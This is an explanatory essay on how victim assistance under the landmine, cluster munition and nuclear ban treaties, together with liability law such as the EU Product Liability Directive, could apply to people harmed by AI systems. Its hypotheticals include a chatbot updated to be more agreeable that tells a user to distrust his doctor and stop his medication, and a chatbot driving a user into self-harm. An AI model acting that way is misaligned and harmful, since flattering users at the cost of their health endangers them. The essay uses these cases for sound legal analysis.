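# Remedy and victim assistance for harms caused by AI systems: lessons from the landmine and cluster munition treaties

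## What assistance, remedy and compensation mean

Victim assistance gives people injured by certain weapons medical care, rehabilitation, psychological support, and help returning to work and community life. Governments that have joined the treaties on landmines and cluster munitions (bombs and shells that scatter many smaller explosives) have promised this help to anyone who needs it, no matter who used the weapon.

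No treaty makes a similar promise to people harmed by artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Banks, employers, police forces and welfare offices use these systems to score and sort people, and some of the scores are wrong. The London policy institute Chatham House found that many sets of AI governance principles contain no provision for remedy, and that people whose rights an AI system violates have no clear path to one. The weapons treaties may offer lessons for filling that gap, but identifying them requires distinguishing between several duties that people commonly call "compensation".

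*The origins and influence of victim assistance* (2022) traces victim assistance mainly through four treaties. The Mine Ban Treaty of 1997, formally the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention, was the first arms treaty to include help for victims. The Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities (2006), a general human rights treaty, set out the rights of all disabled people, which gave states a standard for the help they owe survivors. The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions turned a loosely worded promise into a detailed legal duty, which falls first on the state where the victims live. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (2017) extended that duty to people affected by the use or testing of nuclear weapons.

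### Need, damage and wrong

Suppose that a delivery robot runs into a cyclist and breaks her hip.

Victim assistance starts from the victim's injury. The cyclist needs surgery on her hip, then physiotherapy, and possibly counselling and help finding work she can do sitting down. If a treaty like the ones on landmines covered robots, her own government would owe her these things because she needs them, and nobody would have to show that the robot's maker was careless. States in the Mine Ban Treaty have agreed on six "pillars" of assistance. Four are services like these. The other two, which support those services, are gathering data on the scale of the problem and passing and enforcing the relevant laws.

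Assistance is a legal duty, though governments do not always treat it as one. The Cluster Munition Coalition (2025), a civil society campaign, reminded them that assistance is "not just good will or an act of sympathy". Providing it is not an admission of responsibility for the harm. According to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to assist victims and remediate affected territory*, a state that is party to the nuclear ban treaty must assist affected people under its jurisdiction even if another state caused the harm elsewhere.

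Liability is a legal duty to pay for damage, which in this case would fall on the robot's maker or operator. In an ordinary negligence claim, the cyclist must show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused her injury. Some laws impose strict liability, under which she doesn't have to prove carelessness but must still show that the defendant's product or activity caused the injury. If she wins, the defendant or its insurer pays. If the company has gone bankrupt, or no one can work out why the robot swerved, she may get nothing, however badly hurt she is.

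No-fault compensation pays people who meet set criteria, such as having a listed injury from a listed kind of machine, without requiring them to prove that anyone made a mistake. The cyclist usually still has to show what injured her, which a public hospital would not require. Unlike a hospital, the scheme sends her a payment, and she has to find a physiotherapist herself.

Reparation is what a wrongdoer owes for a wrong. If nobody could reasonably have prevented the collision, there is no wrong to repair. A police force that sent the robot into a crowd knowing that it could not detect people would owe reparation, and money alone would not fully settle the matter. The International Center for Transitional Justice (ICTJ), which advises on justice after mass abuses, regards acknowledgement of responsibility as an essential part of reparation.

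Assistance and reparation can look much alike in practice. Colombia's Law 1448 makes the state responsible for the well-being and redress of victims of the country's armed conflict, but not for the acts they suffered, according to an article from RECOM, a reconciliation network in the Balkans. According to the same article, assistance can still convey a sense of recognition similar to that of reparation. ICTJ's position leaves less room for this view. The disagreement matters for AI because a company or ministry may be willing to pay for counselling but unwilling to say why.

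Others object that assistance lets wrongdoers avoid responsibility. The legal scholar Anna Hood's *You were bombed and now you have to pay for it* (2023) describes how Egypt, Algeria and many other countries of the Global South argued in 2017 that states which had used or tested nuclear weapons should carry the main burden of helping those affected. Nigeria objected that states "should not be made to pay for what they never solicited". These countries lost, and the primary duty fell on the states where the affected people live. The same objection applies to AI. If a government pays for the care of citizens harmed by a foreign company's system, the company keeps its revenue without paying for that care.

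### The five forms of reparation

In December 2005 the UN General Assembly adopted its *Basic Principles and Guidelines on the Right to a Remedy and Reparation*, usually shortened to the Basic Principles. They apply to gross violations of human rights law and serious violations of the law of war, and they create no new legal obligations. Most harms from AI fall far below that threshold. The Basic Principles are useful here because they divide reparation into five forms, and writers on AI have taken up the same division:

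- Restitution returns the person, as far as possible, to the situation before the wrong. A welfare office restores a benefit that it stopped because a fraud-detection system flagged the wrong claimant.
- Compensation covers damage that money can measure, including lost earnings and missed opportunities. An employer pays a rejected applicant the wages she lost when its screening tool misread her record.
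- Rehabilitation means medical and psychological care, and legal and social services. A company provides therapy for a user whom its chatbot drove deeper into self-harm.
- Satisfaction takes in disclosure of the truth, public apology and penalties for those liable. A police chief apologises to a man whom officers arrested on a false face-recognition match, and publishes an account of how it happened.
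- Guarantees of non-repetition change the laws and institutions that let the wrong occur. A legislature bars police from making an arrest on a face-recognition match alone.

The Basic Principles classify these measures a little oddly. They list ending continuing violations as a form of satisfaction, so switching off a system that is still violating people's rights falls in that category. A rule for later systems counts as a guarantee of non-repetition.

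Two other provisions matter when it is hard to identify who caused a harm. A person counts as a victim whether or not anyone has identified the perpetrator. And where the liable party cannot or will not pay, states "should endeavour" to set up national programmes of reparation and other assistance. If a state has already provided reparation and a court later finds a private party liable, that party should repay the state. So although the text starts from wrongdoing, it lets victims receive public money before it is settled who should bear the cost. This fallback is weak, though, because "should endeavour" is soft wording and the preamble only encourages states to set up and expand national compensation funds for victims.

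### Access to remedy

Remedy is the broadest of these terms. It means both the process by which a harmed person can have the harm examined and put right, and the outcome of that process. The main international statement on harms caused by businesses is the United Nations Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. The principles are not legally binding. They rest on three pillars: the duty of states to protect people against abuses by companies and others, the responsibility of companies to respect human rights, and access to remedy for victims.

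The third pillar, Principles 25 to 31, asks states to ensure that people have access to an effective remedy when businesses abuse their rights. Courts are central, supplemented by public bodies such as ombudsman offices and labour tribunals, and then by companies' own complaint channels. Remedies may include an apology, restitution, rehabilitation, compensation, a fine or an order to stop, which overlap heavily with the five forms of reparation. Procedures outside the courts should be legitimate, accessible, predictable, equitable, transparent, compatible with human rights and a source of learning. A company's own channel should also be based on dialogue with the people it serves. Because a company cannot credibly judge complaints against itself, an independent third party should decide any dispute that needs a ruling.

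How much a company should do depends on its part in the harm. Under Principle 22, a business that has caused or contributed to harm should provide a remedy or cooperate in one. This would cover a bank that turns down borrowers because of a discriminatory scoring model and, very likely, the firm that built the model. If a retailer's supplier hires warehouse staff with a biased tool and the retailer did not contribute to the harm, the retailer may help with a remedy, but the Guiding Principles do not require it to provide one.

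In 2017 the United Nations Working Group on Business and Human Rights, a panel of independent experts, observed that the Guiding Principles set criteria for complaint procedures but do not explain what counts as an effective remedy. A procedure could in theory be predictable and transparent and still give most people very little.

In 2025 the United Nations Working Group found that with AI the problems start earlier, because people often do not know that an AI system was involved in what happened to them and so do not realise they have grounds for complaint. Those who do know find the harm hard to document and quantify. The Working Group recommended that governments notify people before AI systems are deployed and when the systems affect their rights, and that they shift the burden of proof onto the businesses and authorities that use the systems. It was unsure how well the complaints procedure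 in the European Union's AI Act would work, partly because the Act does not let public interest organisations lodge complaints themselves.

These problems arise in any arrangement that relies on harmed people to come forward. In principle, victim assistance instead requires the state to identify victims. Mine victims know they have been harmed, however, while people harmed by an AI system may not.

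### Four kinds of AI harm

Whether any of these duties can work depends a good deal on the kind of harm, and "harm from AI" covers at least four different kinds.

Among the harms AI systems cause, bodily or psychological injury to one person most resembles a landmine injury. The cyclist's broken hip is one example, and a breakdown brought on by a chatbot would be another. The victim can be identified, a doctor can examine the injury, and the victim's needs are much the same as a mine survivor's. Causation is harder to prove for psychological injuries, because a defendant can nearly always point to other causes.

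A wrong decision about a person can deprive them of a job, a loan or a benefit without physically injuring them. According to Chatham House, a Finnish tribunal ruled in 2018 that a lender had discriminated against a credit applicant. The lender had refused credit based on payment defaults among other people of the same gender, age, first language and area of residence, rather than the applicant's own record. In Houston, a school district used a private company's algorithm, EVAAS, to decide which teachers to dismiss as ineffective. A federal court let the teachers' challenge go ahead in 2017 because they had no meaningful way to check their scores. The district then settled and stopped using the system. Restitution matters far more in such cases than rehabilitation because the decisions can sometimes be reversed, unlike the loss of a leg.

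Statistical harm to a group is harder to trace to individuals. Suppose a hiring tool invites 30 of every 100 qualified men to interview but only 20 of every 100 equally qualified women. Of 1,000 such women, 200 get an interview, 100 fewer than at the men's rate. But the tool rejects 800 women, and 700 of them would have been rejected anyway. Each rejected woman can therefore show only a one in eight chance that the bias made the difference to her, while many civil courts require her to show that it was more likely than not. Hardly any of the women can prove a loss, although the tool certainly harmed them as a group.

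One system can also cause more than one kind of harm. The Dutch government used a program called SyRI to predict which social security claimants were likely to commit fraud, and ran it only in what it called problem neighbourhoods. A resident investigated because of a bad prediction suffered a wrong decision. The program's use also cast suspicion on the whole neighbourhood, but not on richer districts. In February 2020 a court in The Hague ordered the government to stop using SyRI, a remedy that does not require identifying each person harmed and what they lost.

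When AI harms society at large, everyone may be slightly worse off by about the same amount, so nobody could list the victims even in principle. The University of Padova Human Rights Centre, summarising a June 2026 report by the UN human rights office, gives as examples AI systems that reshape what whole populations read and hear, and mass surveillance that discourages people from exercising collective rights such as protest.

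Chatham House observes that systems built on individual complaints cope better with serious harm to a few people than with harm to many. By that reasoning, every duty described above is easier to apply to the injured cyclist and the refused borrower than to the 800 women. Victim assistance and compensation may not apply to harm to society at all, though satisfaction and guarantees of non-repetition still could.

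There are three competing views of who owes what to people harmed by AI systems. Under the treaty view, the state where they live should meet their needs without waiting for proof of fault. The campaign group Article 36 wants future agreements on weapons and the protection of civilians to include commitments like this, but whether the approach could work for AI is an open question. Under the liability view, whoever builds or uses an AI system should pay for the damage it does, because this is fair and gives companies a reason to be careful. Under the no-fault view, a fund or a general scheme of accident cover should pay everyone who meets its criteria, so that people can get help without having to win a lawsuit against a technology company.

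## The treaty model of assistance without proof of fault

Diplomats and landmine survivors developed the treaty model over about a decade. In the Mine Ban Treaty of 1997, the duty to help victims is one sentence in an article about aid between governments. The cluster munition treaty of 2008 gives that duty its own article, which lists eight tasks, and governments must report on their progress every year.

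### One sentence in the Mine Ban Treaty

Article 6(3) of the Mine Ban Treaty requires each State Party (a state legally bound by the treaty) "in a position to do so" to provide assistance for the care, rehabilitation, and social and economic reintegration of mine victims.

Survivors had to fight for even that. In 1996 two of them, Jerry White and Kenneth Rutherford, founded the Landmine Survivors Network to get survivors a fair hearing within the campaign against mines. According to *The origins and influence of victim assistance*, they met indifference or opposition from some governments and some fellow campaigners. Rutherford complained of people who saw survivors as "poster children" for the cause rather than as equals. The first draft of the treaty, discussed by governments in Brussels in June 1997, contained nothing on assistance. The network and three other organisations issued an angry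 statement, and before the conference ended they had won over South Africa and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). Governments adopted the final text, with the sentence in it, on 18 September. Diplomats and activists praised the new duty, but Brinkert (2006) recalled in *Understanding the Ottawa Convention’s Obligations to Landmine Victims* that it "was certain to be a challenge to implement".

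The main weakness is the phrase "in a position to do so". The treaty does not define it, so each government can judge for itself whether the duty applies. A poor state with thousands of survivors can plausibly reply that it lacks the means, and a rich one that it has already committed its aid budget. The treaty also "glossed over" whether the main responsibility lies with the state where the victim is or with the state that used the weapon, as Reiterer (2011) wrote in *Assisting Cluster Munition Victims*. Markus Reiterer, an Austrian diplomat, had by then led the talks on victims for the cluster munition treaty.

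The drafters were much firmer about stockpiles and mined land. States Parties have four years to destroy their stockpiles and ten to clear mined land, but no deadline for assisting victims. Their annual reports must give the lot numbers of stockpiled mines, where possible, but need not cover victims. *Reporting Guidelines for Articles 6 and 7* (2023), from Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, notes that in 2000 governments added a form headed "Other relevant matters", on which they can describe their work for victims if they choose.

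### The Nairobi plan and the disability convention

Governments never amended the sentence, but they added detail to it through further promises. At their first review conference, in Nairobi in 2004, they adopted a five-year plan, which appears in the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention's *Ending the Suffering Caused by Anti-Personnel Mines*. In it, they accepted that all States Parties were responsible for victims, but that this responsibility fell "first and foremost" on the states whose own citizens had been hurt, and in particular on the 23 with the most victims.

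Those states promised to do their utmost to train surgeons and emergency workers in mined areas, expand physical rehabilitation, help survivors into education and work, and collect better data. They made the same promise about developing psychological support, which the treaty does not mention. Richer states promised continuous funding that followed the priorities of the affected states. The plan encouraged governments to include survivors in their delegations.

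The plan was not binding, but it settled who should go first. Governments also agreed that assistance needed no separate system. Papers of the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention (2008) record the principle that states should make existing health care, social services and laws adequate for "all citizens", including landmine victims. Survivors would therefore use the same clinics as everyone else, where clinics existed.

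The Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, which the UN adopted in December 2006, gave much of this the force of law. It treated disabled people as holders of rights, including rights to health, work and a part in decisions about their own lives, whereas earlier international texts had mostly treated disability as a medical problem to fix. Landmine survivors helped to negotiate the convention and pressed for its reference to peer support, in which one disabled person helps another adjust. A table from the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention (2007) matched the Nairobi promises with articles of the disability convention. The promise of medical care, for example, corresponds to Article 25, on health. A government that had only made a promise in Nairobi could therefore have a legal duty to do much the same thing under the disability convention. By 2022 every affected state in the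 Mine Ban Treaty except Eritrea and Tajikistan had joined the disability convention.

### What the cluster munition treaty requires

Talks on cluster munitions opened in Oslo in February 2007, two months after the UN adopted the disability convention, and many of the same people took part. Campaigners had almost the same speaking rights as governments. The survivors who spoke included Branislav Kapetanović, a former Serbian army deminer who had lost all his limbs in a clearance accident, and Soraj Ghulam Habib, an Afghan boy whose doctors had at first advised his father not to try to save him. Reiterer and a co-author from civil society later credited survivors with helping to win almost universal support for strong provisions on assistance.

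Reiterer remembers the May 2007 text as a weak promise to "endeavor" to provide some assistance, with no reference to human rights, but *The origins and influence of victim assistance* finds human rights language already there. The Diplomatic Conference for the Adoption of a Convention on Cluster Munitions (2008), which met in Dublin that May, adopted a far stronger text.

Article 2(1) of the Convention on Cluster Munitions defines victims, which the Mine Ban Treaty does not. Victims are all people who have suffered death, physical or psychological injury, economic loss, social marginalisation or substantial impairment of the enjoyment of their rights because of the use of cluster munitions, along with their affected families and communities. The definition requires a causal link between the weapon and the harm, but nobody has to establish which army dropped the weapon, whether the target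 was lawful, or whether the commander could have foreseen that some bomblets would fail to explode.

Under Article 5(1), each State Party must "adequately provide" medical care, rehabilitation and psychological support to victims in areas under its jurisdiction or control. The help must take account of age and gender, and the state must provide for victims' social and economic inclusion. It must also make "every effort" to collect reliable data about them. Article 5(2) adds eight tasks. The state must:

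- assess what victims need;
- develop and enforce any laws and policies that this requires;
- draw up a national plan with a budget and a timetable, with a view to making it part of existing work on disability, development and human rights;
- take steps to raise resources at home and abroad;
- not discriminate against victims, among them, or between them and people whose injuries or disabilities have other causes;
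- consult victims and their organisations closely, and actively involve them;
- name a focal point, meaning an office in government that coordinates the work;
- strive to follow good practice in care, rehabilitation and inclusion.

An outsider can easily check some of these, such as whether a government has a plan with a budget, but "adequately" is much harder to check. Reiterer regards the flexibility as useful because it relates assistance to a country's circumstances and capacities. But the flexibility also brings back some of the vagueness of the 1997 treaty, since a government can still argue that poor services are adequate for a poor country.

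The negotiators spent a lot of time on the rule against discrimination. They did not want to improve care for cluster munition victims at the expense of people injured by landmines, or to create a class of victims treated better than other disabled people. But a ban on discrimination alone would have let a government neglect everyone equally and still claim to comply. According to Reiterer, negotiators added a second sentence to prevent this, saying that differences in treatment should depend only on medical, rehabilitative, psychological or socio-economic needs. That sentence lets a state give more to people who need more, but it doesn't really rule out equal neglect, which the requirement of adequate care addresses better.

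Article 6 gives an affected state the right to seek and receive help from other countries, and the state may ask the United Nations or others to help it write a plan. Each State Party "in a position to do so" must help affected states meet their duties to victims and contribute to their economic and social recovery. This loose wording comes from the 1997 treaty, but it now weakens only the duty of other states to contribute, and the state where the victims live can no longer use it to avoid its own duties.

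Article 7 requires each State Party to report to the UN Secretary-General within 180 days of the treaty taking effect for it, and then by 30 April every year. Under Article 7(1)(k), the report must describe progress on assisting victims and collecting data about them. The state must also list the resources it has allocated and any aid it has given to others. If a report is missing or raises concerns, another State Party can ask for clarification, and a reply is due within 28 days. The requesting state can then take the matter to a meeting of all the States Parties, which can suggest ways to resolve it but cannot impose a penalty under this procedure.

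### One survivor's path through the system

Suppose Amina, aged nineteen, herds goats in a country that has joined both weapons treaties and the disability convention. Two foreign armies scattered cluster munitions over the country's hills before she was born. She picks up something that looks like a drinks can, and it explodes. She loses her left hand and the sight in one eye.

Amina's own government owes her almost everything that follows. It must first see that she gets emergency care. The Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention's *Ending the Suffering and Casualties Caused by Anti-Personnel Mines* (2025) sets out the promises that mine treaty states made for 2025 to 2029, which include training villagers as first responders. These promises cover victims of all explosive ordnance, so they apply to Amina even though she picked up a bomblet and not a mine.

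At the hospital, staff record her injury and her needs in a national database. They refer her to other services, using a directory that the government has promised to compile. A rehabilitation centre fits her with an artificial hand and teaches her to use it. If the centre is too far away, a team should travel to her. A counsellor treats her nightmares, and another survivor visits to talk about living with one hand. She can no longer manage the goats and wants to learn bookkeeping, so the state should help her find a course and perhaps a loan.

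Amina's father has given up seasonal work to look after her, and this economic loss makes him a victim under the cluster munition treaty too. Her neighbour Yusuf lost a hand in a threshing machine, and neither weapons treaty counts him as a victim. But the government must not put Amina ahead of him in the queue for artificial hands unless her needs are greater.

The ministry that acts as focal point must consult Amina's survivors' association when it revises the national plan. If the ministry runs short of money, it can ask other States Parties for help.

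One of the states whose armies dropped the bomblets has since joined the cluster munition treaty. Once the treaty bound both countries, Article 4(4) "strongly encouraged" that state to help clear the hills and share what it knows about where its strikes landed. It owes Amina herself no more than any other State Party in a position to help. The other state never joined, so the treaty requires nothing of it. Neither state's treaty obligations to Amina depend on whose bomblet it was, so nobody has to work that out.

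If the artificial hand never arrives, Amina cannot enforce Article 5 herself. Reiterer points out that the article puts an obligation on the state without granting rights to the people affected. Amina would have to rely on her country's own laws or on human rights treaties.

### Why the victim's own state goes first

Negotiators asked whether the state that used the weapon should bear the main responsibility. In 2007 states with cluster munition victims met in Belgrade and unanimously accepted responsibility for assisting the victims on their own territory. According to Reiterer, they did so because they already had a general responsibility for the well-being of people within their borders, and because likely donor states had clearly committed to helping. Many of the affected states could not afford this duty and accepted it partly in exchange for the promise of support, which negotiators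 later wrote into Article 6(7) of the treaty.

Making the state where victims live responsible for assistance has practical advantages. Unlike a foreign army, that state already runs the hospitals, schools and welfare offices there, and it knows local conditions. Reiterer contrasts Albania, where roughly 300 survivors are concentrated mainly in one region, with Laos, where tens of thousands are scattered throughout the country. The two would need very different plans. A duty on the user of the weapon would fail whenever the user stayed outside the treaty or denied having used it, and survivors would have to wait while governments argued.

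The arrangement also puts little burden on the states that used the weapons. Article 4(4) covers only weapons that a state used before the treaty bound it, and it encourages that state to help clear land, without mentioning victims. An ICRC booklet describes the treaty as setting a norm that those who fight "can no longer walk away" from the long-term consequences of their weapons. This may be right as a moral claim, but it overstates what the treaty requires of a state that bombed another country decades ago.

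The United Nations' *Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons* (2017) went further. Article 6 keeps the first duty on the state where the affected people live, and its list of services comes almost word for word from the cluster munition treaty. But Article 6(3) adds that this does not affect the duties of any other state, and Article 7(6) gives any State Party that has used or tested nuclear weapons "a responsibility to provide adequate assistance to affected States Parties". Article 7(6) omits the words "in a position to do so", so these states cannot cite limited resources as a reason not to help. This was a partial concession to the countries of the Global South, whose objections Hood describes.

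Article 7(6) has had little practical application. It creates a responsibility towards states, not individual victims, and binds only States Parties. No state that has used or tested nuclear weapons has joined, and neither have some affected states. The United States carried out 67 nuclear tests in the Marshall Islands between 1946 and 1958. According to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *Marshall Islands*, the islands' government voted to adopt the treaty in 2017 but has not joined it. The treaty therefore binds neither the state that carried out the tests nor the state where they took place.

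The nuclear treaty is also weaker than its predecessor because it does not define "victim" or require governments to report on assistance. In 2022 its States Parties agreed only to develop guidelines for voluntary reports.

### The case for copying the model

The campaigners who helped to win these provisions want similar ones in future agreements. Article 36's *The value of 'victim assistance' in international agreements* recommends Articles 2, 5 and 6 of the cluster munition treaty as the template and urges governments to treat assistance as an opportunity to direct attention and resources to victims. The group was writing about war, and applying the model to hiring software or chatbots is a much bigger step, but there are good reasons to consider it.

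Under the treaty model, victims would not have to prove what caused their harm in order to get care. Suppose that a man with a history of depression has a breakdown after months of conversations with a chatbot. In court, the company would blame the depression, but a clinic would treat him whatever the cause. If a treaty used the definition in Article 2(1) of the Convention on Cluster Munitions, someone would still have to decide whether the chatbot caused the breakdown before counting him as a victim. But if the government may not favour him over other patients with the same needs, that decision would hardly affect his care.

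Radiation raises a similar problem, because a cancer may appear decades after exposure and have several possible causes. *The origins and influence of victim assistance* suggests defining nuclear victims as people whose rights the harm has impaired, which would make medical proof less important, though the harm must still come from the weapon. Kazakhstan, where the Soviet Union tested nuclear weapons, takes a more practical approach to one benefit. Women who live in the radiation exposure zone get 24 weeks of paid maternity leave instead of the usual 18, without having to show that radiation has hurt them. Similarly, a government could offer counselling to anyone who used a certain chatbot before its maker withdrew it.

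Victims could also get help without suing. To sue, the cyclist hit by the delivery robot would have to find a lawyer and obtain the robot's records, which the company controls. Under the treaty model, she would only need to have been hurt and to live in a country that has accepted the duty to assist victims.

The treaty model also fits the timing of victims' needs better than a lawsuit does. Amina needs surgery today, and she may need new artificial hands for the next sixty years. A court usually rules after the first need has passed and often awards a single sum based on a guess about the rest of her life. The duty in Article 5 has no end date, and Reiterer calls assistance "a long-lasting and complex commitment". However, the Convention on Cluster Munitions' *Review of the Vientiane Action Plan* (2014) acknowledged that the gap between governments' intentions and survivors' experience "remains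 wide".

The model suits injuries much better than wrong decisions. A woman whom a bank's scoring system wrongly refused a loan has suffered economic loss, so a definition like the one in Article 2(1) could include her. Article 5 would then offer her medical care, counselling and help with work. But she wants her score corrected and the loan reconsidered, and Article 5 does not require anyone to reverse a decision.

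### Does it let the wrongdoer off?

Critics have often called the nuclear ban treaty unfair, a charge that the International Human Rights Clinic's *Victim Assistance and Environmental Remediation* lists among the "myths" about the treaty. The advocacy group Article 36 replies that almost every state can contribute something, which keeps the burden on each state manageable, and that affected states and individuals can still seek compensation from the states that carried out the nuclear tests.

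That reply is legally sound but offers victims little in practice. Someone who could not sue a nuclear power before the treaty is no better able to do so afterwards. The treaties also give an affected state no way to claim its costs from the state that did the damage, and they have no counterpart to the repayment rule in the Basic Principles. The 2014 review described assistance as "a key component of the remedy" for cluster munition harm, which implies that assistance alone is not a full remedy. Amina has an artificial hand, but nobody has apologised to her, told her what happened or compensated her for losing her hand.

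The objection is much stronger for AI than for weapons, for two reasons. One is that the weapons treaties also ban the weapon. The Harvard clinic explains that prohibitions prevent future harm, while assistance deals with the harm that remains. Assistance does not need to deter anyone, because the ban does that. Governments have not banned scoring systems or chatbots, and most do not want to. If the public paid for the injuries these products cause, companies would have less reason to make them safer, and taxpayers would in effect subsidise the least careful ones.

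The other reason is that the user of a weapon is often out of reach, while the company behind an AI system usually is not. Affected states took on the duty of care first partly because survivors could not wait for foreign armies to admit what they had done. A company that sells a chatbot can usually be identified and has money, and it often does business in the victim's country. When the company is bankrupt or abroad, or the victim does not know which system was involved, the reasoning behind the treaties applies almost unchanged. In other cases, a government could copy the duty to provide care immediately and add a right to recover the cost from the company, which the weapons treaties lack.

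## The case for liability

If a government treats injured people first and bills the company afterwards, someone still has to establish that the company owes the money. Under the liability view, this is the main task, because whoever caused the damage should pay for it, and a court should decide if the parties disagree. The European Union (EU) has gone a long way in applying this view to AI, with new rules on defective products that explicitly cover software.

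### What liability is supposed to achieve

Liability can cover losses that medical care does not. A public hospital could mend the hip of the cyclist the delivery robot hit, but it would not replace her bicycle or four months of lost wages. A court would try to put her, as far as money can, in the position she would have been in without the collision.

Liability also gives companies a reason to prevent harm. Suppose a safer version of a chatbot would cost its maker €2 million and prevent 100 injuries, each causing losses of €50,000. If the maker has to cover those losses, it faces a €5 million bill and will probably release the safer version. If victims and public clinics bear the losses, the maker saves €2 million by doing nothing.

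That argument depends on victims claiming and winning. If only 30 of the 100 do, the bill falls to €1.5 million, and leaving the chatbot as it is becomes the cheaper choice. The economists A. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell argued in 1998 that courts should correct for this by multiplying damages. Each of the 30 would then receive 100/30 times their loss, which brings the bill back to €5 million. American courts sometimes award damages above the victim's loss, but European courts mostly do not.

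A lawsuit can also bring out the facts. If a chatbot encouraged someone to harm himself, a court can order the company to hand over its records, and a judgment sets out publicly what went wrong. A clinic treating him has no reason to find out why the chatbot did this and no power to make the company explain. For some victims, bringing out the facts matters more than the money, though many cases end in private settlements before a judge makes any findings.

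### The EU's Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), usually called the revised Product Liability Directive, replaces rules from 1985. It covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. A correction in May 2026 changed the original wording, "after 9 December", which would have left products launched on that day under neither the old rules nor the new ones.

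The directive makes manufacturers liable for damage from defective products even if they took all reasonable care. This is strict liability, though EU lawmakers call it "no-fault liability". It differs from a no-fault scheme because the victim must still prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. In the preamble, the European Union calls liability without fault "the sole means of adequately addressing" the problem of sharing the risks of modern technology fairly. Supporters of the treaty model or of compensation funds would dispute this.

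Software, including AI systems, counts as a product, whether it runs on a phone or on a company's servers and whether or not the user pays. Free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity is exempt, but a company that builds it into something it sells is liable for its defects. If someone downloads a hobbyist's free chatbot and runs it at home, probably no one is liable for defects in the chatbot.

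The damage must be of a listed kind: death, bodily injury, medically recognised psychological injury, damage to property, or the loss or corruption of data. Property and data used for work are mostly excluded. Compensation must cover all the financial losses that result from the damage, such as lost income. Payment for pain and suffering depends on national law.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider foreseeable use, including careless use and the behaviour of children, and any ability of the product to keep learning after launch. A maker cannot escape liability by listing every possible danger in a warning, or by arguing that it did not expect the behaviour of a system designed to learn.

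A directive binds governments, and a victim normally cannot rely on it against a company until her country has written it into national law. The deadline for doing so is 9 December 2026. Januschewsky (2026) reported in *Neue Produkthaftung*, five days before the deadline, that Austria's draft law had gone through consultation but the government had not yet sent parliament a bill.

### A chatbot injury, step by step

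Consider again the man with a history of depression who has a breakdown after months of conversations with a chatbot. Suppose he is called Marek and lives in Gdańsk, and that Poland has put the directive into law. A Californian company launched the chatbot in February 2027 and updated it in May to make it more agreeable. After the update, it told Marek that he was right to distrust his doctor and could stop taking his medication. He stopped, spent five weeks in hospital and lost his job.

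Marek's lawyer first has to show that the directive applies. The launch date puts the chatbot under the new rules. If the company had launched it in 2025, the old rules would apply, unless a later update changed it so substantially that the law treated it as a new product.

The company will probably argue that Marek was harmed by words, which are not a product. The preamble does say that "information", such as the contents of media files and e-books, is not a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, under the old directive, that a newspaper was not a defective product merely because its health column gave dangerous advice. A reader had followed the column's advice to leave grated horseradish on her skin for hours and had a toxic reaction. Marek's lawyer can answer that a newspaper prints what a columnist wrote, whereas a chatbot generates its replies by running software, and the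 preamble recognises that software can cause damage "through its execution". This seems the better reading, but no court has yet applied the new directive, and most claims over chatbot conversations will depend on which reading courts adopt.

His injury is easier to bring within the rules. A psychiatrist diagnosed it and he needed treatment, so it counts as damage to psychological health. If he had only been miserable for a few months, he would have no claim. His lost wages count because they follow from the injury. The health service that paid for his hospital stay may also be able to claim, since the directive lets anyone who has legally taken over a victim's claim pursue it. This means a state can treat victims and recover the cost later, if national law transfers their claims to it.

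He must then prove the defect, and the evidence is in California. If he can make his claim plausible, in this case with his chat history and medical records, the court must order the company to disclose relevant evidence, such as its tests of the May update. The court can require the company to present this evidence in a form he can understand, and can restrict who sees trade secrets. The company can also ask for evidence from him, and he may have to hand over years of intimate conversations.

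The court could presume that the chatbot was defective if the company failed to disclose the evidence, if the chatbot broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this sort of injury, or if it had obviously malfunctioned. If the company does disclose its tests, and they show that the updated version agreed far more often with users who wanted to stop their medication, Marek can use them to prove the defect directly.

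Marek still has to show that the defect caused his breakdown, and the company will blame his depression. If such a defect typically causes this kind of harm, the court must presume that it did so here. Otherwise, if proof is excessively difficult, he has to show only that the defect was a likely cause, which is a lower standard than many national courts apply, and he does not have to explain how the AI system works. The company may rebut any of these presumptions, for instance with evidence that he had stopped taking his medication before the update.

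The company cannot exclude liability through its terms of use, and it cannot argue that the defect arose after the launch, because the update was under its control. It could argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, but its own tests undermine that. Its best remaining argument is that Marek was careless in ignoring his doctor, since a court may reduce an award, even to nothing, when the victim's fault contributed to the damage.

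Marek can sue the company's authorised representative in the EU, if it has one, as well as the company itself. He has three years from when he knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and whom to sue. He also loses the right to sue ten years after the product's launch, or after 25 years if the injury was slow to appear.

### What the directive leaves out

According to the directive's preamble, purely economic loss, invasion of privacy and discrimination do not by themselves give rise to a claim. The woman wrongly refused a loan by a bank's scoring system has lost money but was not injured, so she gets nothing under the directive. The same is true of the women rejected by the hiring tool, even if one of them could prove that she lost the job because of bias. All of them may have claims under other laws, such as those on equality or data protection.

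The exclusion also matters for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks such as shopping or moving money for a user. The French trade site ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) notes that JPMorgan makes customers bear losses caused by an agent. A company that sells an agent under its own brand will be liable under the directive if the agent injures someone, but not if it only loses the customer's savings.

Only human beings can claim, so companies that suffer harm are excluded. Harm from systems not yet in use is also generally excluded, because a manufacturer has a complete defence if it never placed the product on the market or put it into service. Jahangir (2026) points out in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* that incidents with AI agents have made this gap more prominent, because some harm now occurs during testing.

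The European Commission proposed a second EU law, the AI Liability Directive, in September 2022 but later withdrew it. The directive would have covered claims based on fault, so victims would still have had to show that someone had done wrong. But according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*, courts could have ordered AI providers to produce evidence and, under certain conditions, presumed causation. Since national law decides which losses a fault claim covers, the directive might have helped people refused loans as well as injured patients.

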